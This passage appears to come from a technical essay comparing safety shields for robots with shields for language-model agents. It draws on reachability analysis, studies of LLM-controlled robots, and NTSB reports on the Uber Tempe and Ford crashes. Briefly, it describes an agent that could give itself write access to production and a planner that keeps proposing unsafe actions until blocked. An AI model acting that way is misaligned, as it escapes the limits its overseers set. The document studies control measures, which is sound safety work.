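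| Type of instruction | Example | Runs | Instruction respected, language filter | Instruction respected, obstacle filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area to avoid | Avoid the swimming pool | 20 | 100% | 25% |
| Position relative to an object | Do not go beneath the table | 25 | 100% | 80% |
| Distance to keep | Stay 0.25 m from cars | 10 | 100% | 0% |
| Speed | Move slowly near the sofa | 30 | 93% | 17% |
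| Combination | Avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 15 | 93% | 33% |
| Vague intention | Be extra careful near stairs | 10 | 100% | 0% |

These rates amount to 107 of 110 runs for the language filter and 35 of 110 for the obstacle filter. The categories are small, however, and ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 31 per cent. The robot also sometimes obeyed an instruction without finishing the task. With vague instructions, it reached its goal safely in only 60 per cent of runs, because the map of forbidden areas was too large or the filter kept overriding the planner. The simulation gave the robot perfect knowledge of its position and noise-free sensors. A real robot in a cluttered office did obey an instruction not to go under a standing desk, but the filter has no formal guarantee.

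The language model filled in the form correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked the user for clarification in the other eight. Feng and colleagues also describe systems with other designs. In one, by Brunke and colleagues (2025), a model that handles images and language infers which constraints matter in a scene, and a control barrier filter then keeps a robot arm within them. Another, by Wu and colleagues (2025), links language to a learned model of the world and uses that model's predictions to steer the robot. According to Feng and colleagues, this system needs a lot of manual engineering and works only in a narrow domain.

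These systems are strong evidence that a shield can enforce some rules about meaning. But the robot interprets the instruction only once, when it creates the constraint. It turns "over the laptop" into a region of space, and the shield can then check any of the arm's infinitely many movements by measuring distances. The camera can still mistake the laptop for a tray, but a designer can measure how often that happens by placing laptops in front of it.

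Language agents can use the same approach when the vague part is the instruction. If a user says "don't spend much on taxis", a language model can propose a £30 limit per journey, the user can confirm it, and a program can enforce it exactly. *MENTOR*'s solver for call arguments could apply such a limit. The approach doesn't help with the assistant's personal-data rule, because that instruction is clear enough and the vagueness is in each new email. The household robot that must not frighten visitors has the same problem, because its shield would have to judge each new movement or remark.

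## What replaces physical invariants?

A robot arm carrying water towards a laptop has motors of limited strength, so a shield can calculate every position the arm could reach in the next moment and intervene before it gets too close. This calculation relies on a physical invariant, a fact about motion or matter that always holds, such as a limit on acceleration. People who think shielding a language agent differs in kind argue that its shield has no such facts to rely on.

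### How a braking limit becomes a safety margin

Suppose a wheeled robot travels at 10 metres per second, and neither its motors nor its brakes can change its speed by more than 5 metres per second each second. A tenth of a second later, it will have moved between 0.975 and 1.025 metres, whatever its controller commands. This range is the robot's reachable set, the set of all states it could be in after a given time. After a full second, the range runs from 7.5 to 12.5 metres.

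The same limit determines how early the robot has to brake for an obstacle:

- **Braking.** The robot takes two seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is 5 metres per second, so it covers 10 metres.
- **Delay.** If the computer and brakes take half a second to respond, the robot covers another 5 metres first.
- **Range error.** If the sensor can overstate the distance by up to 2 metres, the designer adds 2 metres.

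The shield therefore has to start braking when the sensor shows an obstacle 17 metres away. The table shows how this margin changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Braking | Delay | Range error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 m | 5 m | 2 m | 17 m |
| The sensor can be wrong by 4 m | 10 m | 5 m | 4 m | 19 m |
| The true speed may be 11 m/s | 12.1 m | 5.5 m | 2 m | 19.6 m |
| Ice reduces braking to 1 m/s² | 50 m | 5 m | 2 m | 57 m |

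Doubling the sensor's error adds only two metres to the safety margin. The designer needs to know only the upper limit of the error, not its actual value. The last row shows that the physical limit is also an assumption. A margin based on braking tests on dry asphalt is wrong on ice, just as a labeller's error rates measured on clear days are wrong in fog.

### Language models that control robots

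Some robots take their commands from a language model. Their controller is like the email assistant's, but their actions move a body that obeys the laws of motion. They therefore help show whether the difficulty of shielding comes from the controller or from the world its actions affect.

Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, built a shield for such robots without writing down equations of motion. They first recorded 600 steps of driving in an empty area. GPT-4o then received the robot's position, heading and distance readings, and returned a three-step plan, with a forward speed and a turning speed for each step.

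For each step, the shield fits a linear rule to the recordings and uses it to predict where the command will take the robot. It then widens the prediction into a region that contains the true reachable set, allowing for the rule's largest errors on the recordings, random noise, and situations that fall between the recorded ones.

The last allowance requires the robot's motion to be smooth. If two situations differ slightly, the next states may differ by at most L times as much, where L is a fixed number called the Lipschitz constant. If L were 1.1, an initial error of 10 centimetres could grow to at most 13.3 centimetres over three steps. Hafez and colleagues estimate L from the recordings and assume they have enough data to do so.

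If a predicted region touches an obstacle, the shield adjusts the plan in small steps until the region is clear. If it finds no safe plan in time, the robot follows its last safe plan, which ends with the robot standing still. The proof is by induction. At the start, the robot can stay safe by braking. At every later step, it has either a newly checked plan or the previous one, and both end in a safe stop. The proof does not depend on how well the language model plans.

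The proof requires every obstacle to stay still and the robot to sense all of them instantly. Hafez and colleagues note that a designer can allow for limited sensing by using the robot's top speed and braking distance to calculate a minimum detection distance, as in the 17-metre example.

They report no collisions in simulations with three or five obstacles and plans of three to ten steps, but they don't give the number of runs. The robot could pass within 0.1 metres of an obstacle, while a filter that looked only one step ahead had to keep 0.5 metres away and still allowed some collisions. The method also worked on a small physical vehicle, but a ten-camera motion-capture system tracked its position, so the test avoided much of the perception problem.

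In a second study, *SafeTap*, Rodríguez and Sánchez simulate a four-legged robot that takes orders in ordinary language. They use one language model to translate each order into a 17-bit string that records foot contacts, gait, speed, turning, crouching and jumping. There are 131,072 such strings, so even "Let's dance like a kangaroo" becomes one of a finite list of actions. Another 20 bits describe the terrain, slope, nearby obstacles, wind, battery and external disturbances.

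The shield's rules compare these values. For example, the speed level must not exceed 3 on slippery ground, and the robot must not gallop on a steep slope. The shield encodes physical knowledge as limits on what the environment can do, such as a slope reading that can change by at most 2 levels between steps. But the terrain can change from flat to slippery without warning, so the shield must be able to respond immediately.

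Four simulated robots each ran 120 scenarios of 1,000 steps. The table gives the total number of rule violations.

| Source of the orders | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | 495 | 0 |
| Language-model planner | 560 | 0 |
| Planner that receives explanations of corrections | 356 | 0 |

Another language model generated the explanations. In longer runs, they reduced the planner's repeated unsafe proposals by about 59 per cent, so its reaction to being blocked was helpful here.

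The zero violations show that the shield enforced its rules on exact simulated readings, but not that those rules keep a robot upright. In a test with strange or vague orders, Rodríguez and Sánchez counted 104 instability events without the shield but gave no figure for the shielded robots. The shield cut the average speed level in that test from about 11 to 7. A real robot would need a labeller to recognise slippery ground, but Rodríguez and Sánchez leave uncertain perception to future work, along with sensor noise and the physics of foot contact.

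Like RoboGuard, which protected a wheeled robot from harmful prompts, both shields work even though a language model chooses the actions. Putting a language model in control therefore does not by itself create a difference in kind. The remaining question is whether a shield can still limit the consequences when the actions affect files, accounts or people.

### A file command has no margin

On a Unix command line, `rm *.log` deletes the files in the current folder whose names end in ".log". Adding a space after the asterisk gives `rm * .log`, which deletes every ordinary file in the folder, while adding a second space after `rm` changes nothing.

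Hafez and colleagues need a smoothness assumption that fails here if distance means the number of changed characters. Changing one character can turn a command that deletes ten files into one that deletes ten thousand, so no useful value of L exists. A shield can't assume that a command is safe just because it closely resembles a safe one. If it blocked everything that resembled a dangerous command, the agent could do very little.

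By the test used here, this is a difference in kind when the reachability theorem is applied to the text of commands. But instead of measuring distance in characters, a designer can have a program expand the asterisk into an exact list of files before the command runs and compare it with a list of files the agent may delete. The robot needs a margin because its estimate of its position is inexact, whereas this check has no measurement error to allow for.

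### Errors that distance cannot absorb

Margins also protect robots less than the 17-metre example suggests, because they allow for errors in an obstacle's measured position but not for a failure to recognise the obstacle. The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, in which the car's software detected a pedestrian but classified her inconsistently, shows how the two kinds of error can interact.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, radar first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within these limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It had more than twice that distance, but its software kept reclassifying what was ahead.

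| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately standing still and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
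| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions, and with them the evidence that it was moving across the road. By the time the software predicted a collision, the car was about 22 metres away and needed at least 27 metres to stop, even with immediate full braking. The software then delayed braking for another second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

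A shield based on reachable sets could have used the pedestrian's position without knowing what she was. Suppose the designer assumes any unknown object can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction. The car needs 42 metres to stop and covers that distance in about two seconds, during which the object could move about four metres. The shield must therefore brake if anything that could move is within four metres of the car's path when the car is 42 metres away.

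This rule would probably have stopped the Uber car. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and the software had placed the pedestrian in the neighbouring lane. But the rule would also make the car brake for people waiting at the kerb, so it replaces recognition errors with over-blocking. After the crash, Uber made a less drastic repair by having the software keep an object's position history when its classification changes.

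Such repairs don't help if the sensors miss the object. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a more recent example. In March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car on a motorway in Philadelphia at about 71 miles per hour. Its automatic emergency braking, which works much like a shield on the driver's actions, did not engage.

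The Ford's radar and camera system detected the stationary car about 15 metres away, only 0.4 seconds before impact. Even with immediate braking at 7 metres per second squared, the Ford would have needed about 72 metres to stop. The system's confidence in the detection was also too low to trigger a braking request. The NTSB thinks only the radar had detected the car. Because radar can mistake bridges and other fixed structures for hazards, manufacturers may delay or prevent emergency braking when there is no other evidence.

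The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, with speeding as a contributing factor. It did not name late detection as the cause, but the crash still shows that the 2 metres allowed for range error do not help when the sensor reports nothing.

A labeller that overlooks a patient's name in an email makes a similar mistake. Robots still have an advantage, because a car approaching an obstacle has many chances to detect it, while a shield usually checks an email once before it goes out. Extra chances help less when the same confusion persists, as it did for more than four seconds in Tempe.

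The comparison therefore depends on the type of error. Physical margins are best at absorbing measurement errors, which a program that looks up a file path doesn't make. They are much weaker against recognition errors, which are the main problem for the assistant's personal-data rule.

### Invariants that engineers build

A shield can also rely on facts about software, which are often exact. For example, a file system can refuse a write request however persuasively an agent words it. The table lists four examples and their limits.

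| Invariant | What it prevents | Who supplies it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Reading or changing a file without the right to do so | The administrator | It allows every misuse of a right the agent does have |
| Type | Putting text where a tool expects a whole number of pence | The tool's developer | It doesn't distinguish £100 from £1,000 |
| Spending cap | Exceeding a fixed total | The bank or the shield's designer | It allows harmful payments below the cap |
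| Transaction | Leaving a group of database changes half finished | The programmer who groups the changes | It covers only systems that take part |

Some of these invariants also allow a margin, because the error is bounded, as a robot's error in metres is. If the assistant pays in a foreign currency and the exchange rate may be wrong by up to 2 per cent, the shield can enforce a £1,000 cap by stopping at £980.

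Software invariants can also limit what happens next, much as an acceleration limit does. The shield from Baheri and Wei relies on the designer to list every state a call could lead to, so it can allow an action that never appears in the logs, as long as none of the listed outcomes leads to harm. They compared it in a simulated file system with a simpler shield that blocked every combination of state and action with fewer than ten logged uses. Both were safe, but the simpler shield blocked about 77 of the 96 combinations, while theirs blocked about 4.

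Physical laws apply whether or not a designer has written them down, but a permission exists only because an administrator has set it. An update can remove the permission, and a new tool can open a route around it, as the unchecked tools did in the simulated evacuation planner. Baheri and Wei therefore limit their certificate to cases where the environment, interface, permissions, choice of facts and definition of harm stay the same.

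The agent may also be able to change a software invariant. In Baheri and Wei's file system, for example, it could give itself write access to production, whereas a car can't improve its brakes by steering differently. A designer has to treat any permission the agent can change as part of the state, and shield the tool that changes it.

Software invariants don't protect people from harm that occurs outside the software. If the assistant's email persuades a customer to cancel their insurance, the effect depends on what the customer believes and does. If the designer lists harm as a possible outcome of every email and can't estimate its probability from the logs, the shield must block all emails. Nobody can estimate that probability for every message the assistant might write, so by the test used here, shielding a language agent differs in kind from shielding a robot that relies on learned perception.

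That conclusion depends on the definition of harm. If the company only wants to prevent unauthorised payments from its own accounts, it can check the payments and ignore the customer's beliefs. An aircraft's shield is similarly narrow. It keeps the aircraft on the taxiway but doesn't prevent a passenger from missing a connection.

Disclosure is also difficult because no database transaction can reverse it. A stolen parcel is in one place at a time, and its owner may get it back, but the recipient of a medical record can copy it and send it to any number of people. A designer can limit the harm by never giving the assistant access to the record, but an assistant that answers patients' questions may need it.

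Other people's systems cause a similar problem. A database can undo its own changes if an order fails halfway, but it can't recall an email or make a supplier take back goods. The supplier may offer a cancellation tool, but it works only as long as the supplier honours it. Robots also share the world with others. The theorem from Hafez and colleagues excludes moving obstacles for simplicity, but another driver's car has limits on its speed and turning, so an engineer can extend the reachable sets to include it. A supplier's website has no equivalent limits unless the supplier guarantees them.

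### When stopping is safe

When a shield blocks every other action, the obvious fallback for a software agent is to stop. Baheri and Wei assume in their proof that stopping is always safe if no harm has occurred yet, but a vehicle's designer often can't make that assumption.

Arizona's 2018 rules for testing driverless cars, which the NTSB quotes, give a complete stop as an example of a reasonably safe state. But all three people killed in the two Ford crashes that the NTSB investigated were drivers of cars that had stopped in traffic lanes. In the Philadelphia crash, one car had probably broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. A car that brakes to avoid one collision may become the obstacle in another, so its shield has to check that the car can reach a place where it can safely stop.

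A software agent has no momentum. If the shield blocks a call to delete a database, the database stays as it was, and the agent can wait an hour without getting closer to the deletion. In this respect, the file-system agent has a stronger fallback than a fast car, because the shield can act at the last moment before an irreversible call.

The advantage disappears if an earlier call started something that continues by itself, such as a scheduled payment or a program that sends a thousand emails. Stopping the agent doesn't stop it, so the shield must also be able to cancel it.

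Stopping can also do harm halfway through a task. Suppose an agent moves customer records to a new system by deleting each old record and then creating the new one. If the shield stops it between the two steps, the customer has no record. Creating the new record first solves this case, and so does a transaction if both records are in the same database. If neither fix is possible, the shield must allow the first step only if the agent will be able to finish safely. This is the same backward computation that kept the drone away from the building, but stopping is no longer safe in every state.

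Inaction is harmful in some tasks, such as renewing an insurance policy by midnight or disconnecting a computer that is under attack. Baheri and Wei count only harmful calls, so an insurance policy that lapses because the agent stopped would count as safe. They also prove that a shield that allows only HALT always meets the risk limit, and call it "safe and useless". If the designer adds "policy lapsed" to the forbidden states, stopping just before midnight is no longer safe, and the proof needs a different fallback.

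HALT hands control to a person, which helps only if that person responds in time. Uber's software relied on the same fallback in Tempe. When it detected the emergency, it delayed braking without alerting the operator, who was supposed to take over. According to the NTSB, she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down until about a second before the crash. The software alerted her 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took the steering wheel with 0.02 seconds left.

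A designer can plan for this delay much as an engineer plans for braking. If a reviewer answers within four hours and the renewal takes one hour, the shield must hand the task over at least five hours before midnight. This margin is in time instead of distance, and it works only if the reviewer answers within four hours. The designer has to check that assumption, just as an engineer has to check the tyres' grip on the road.
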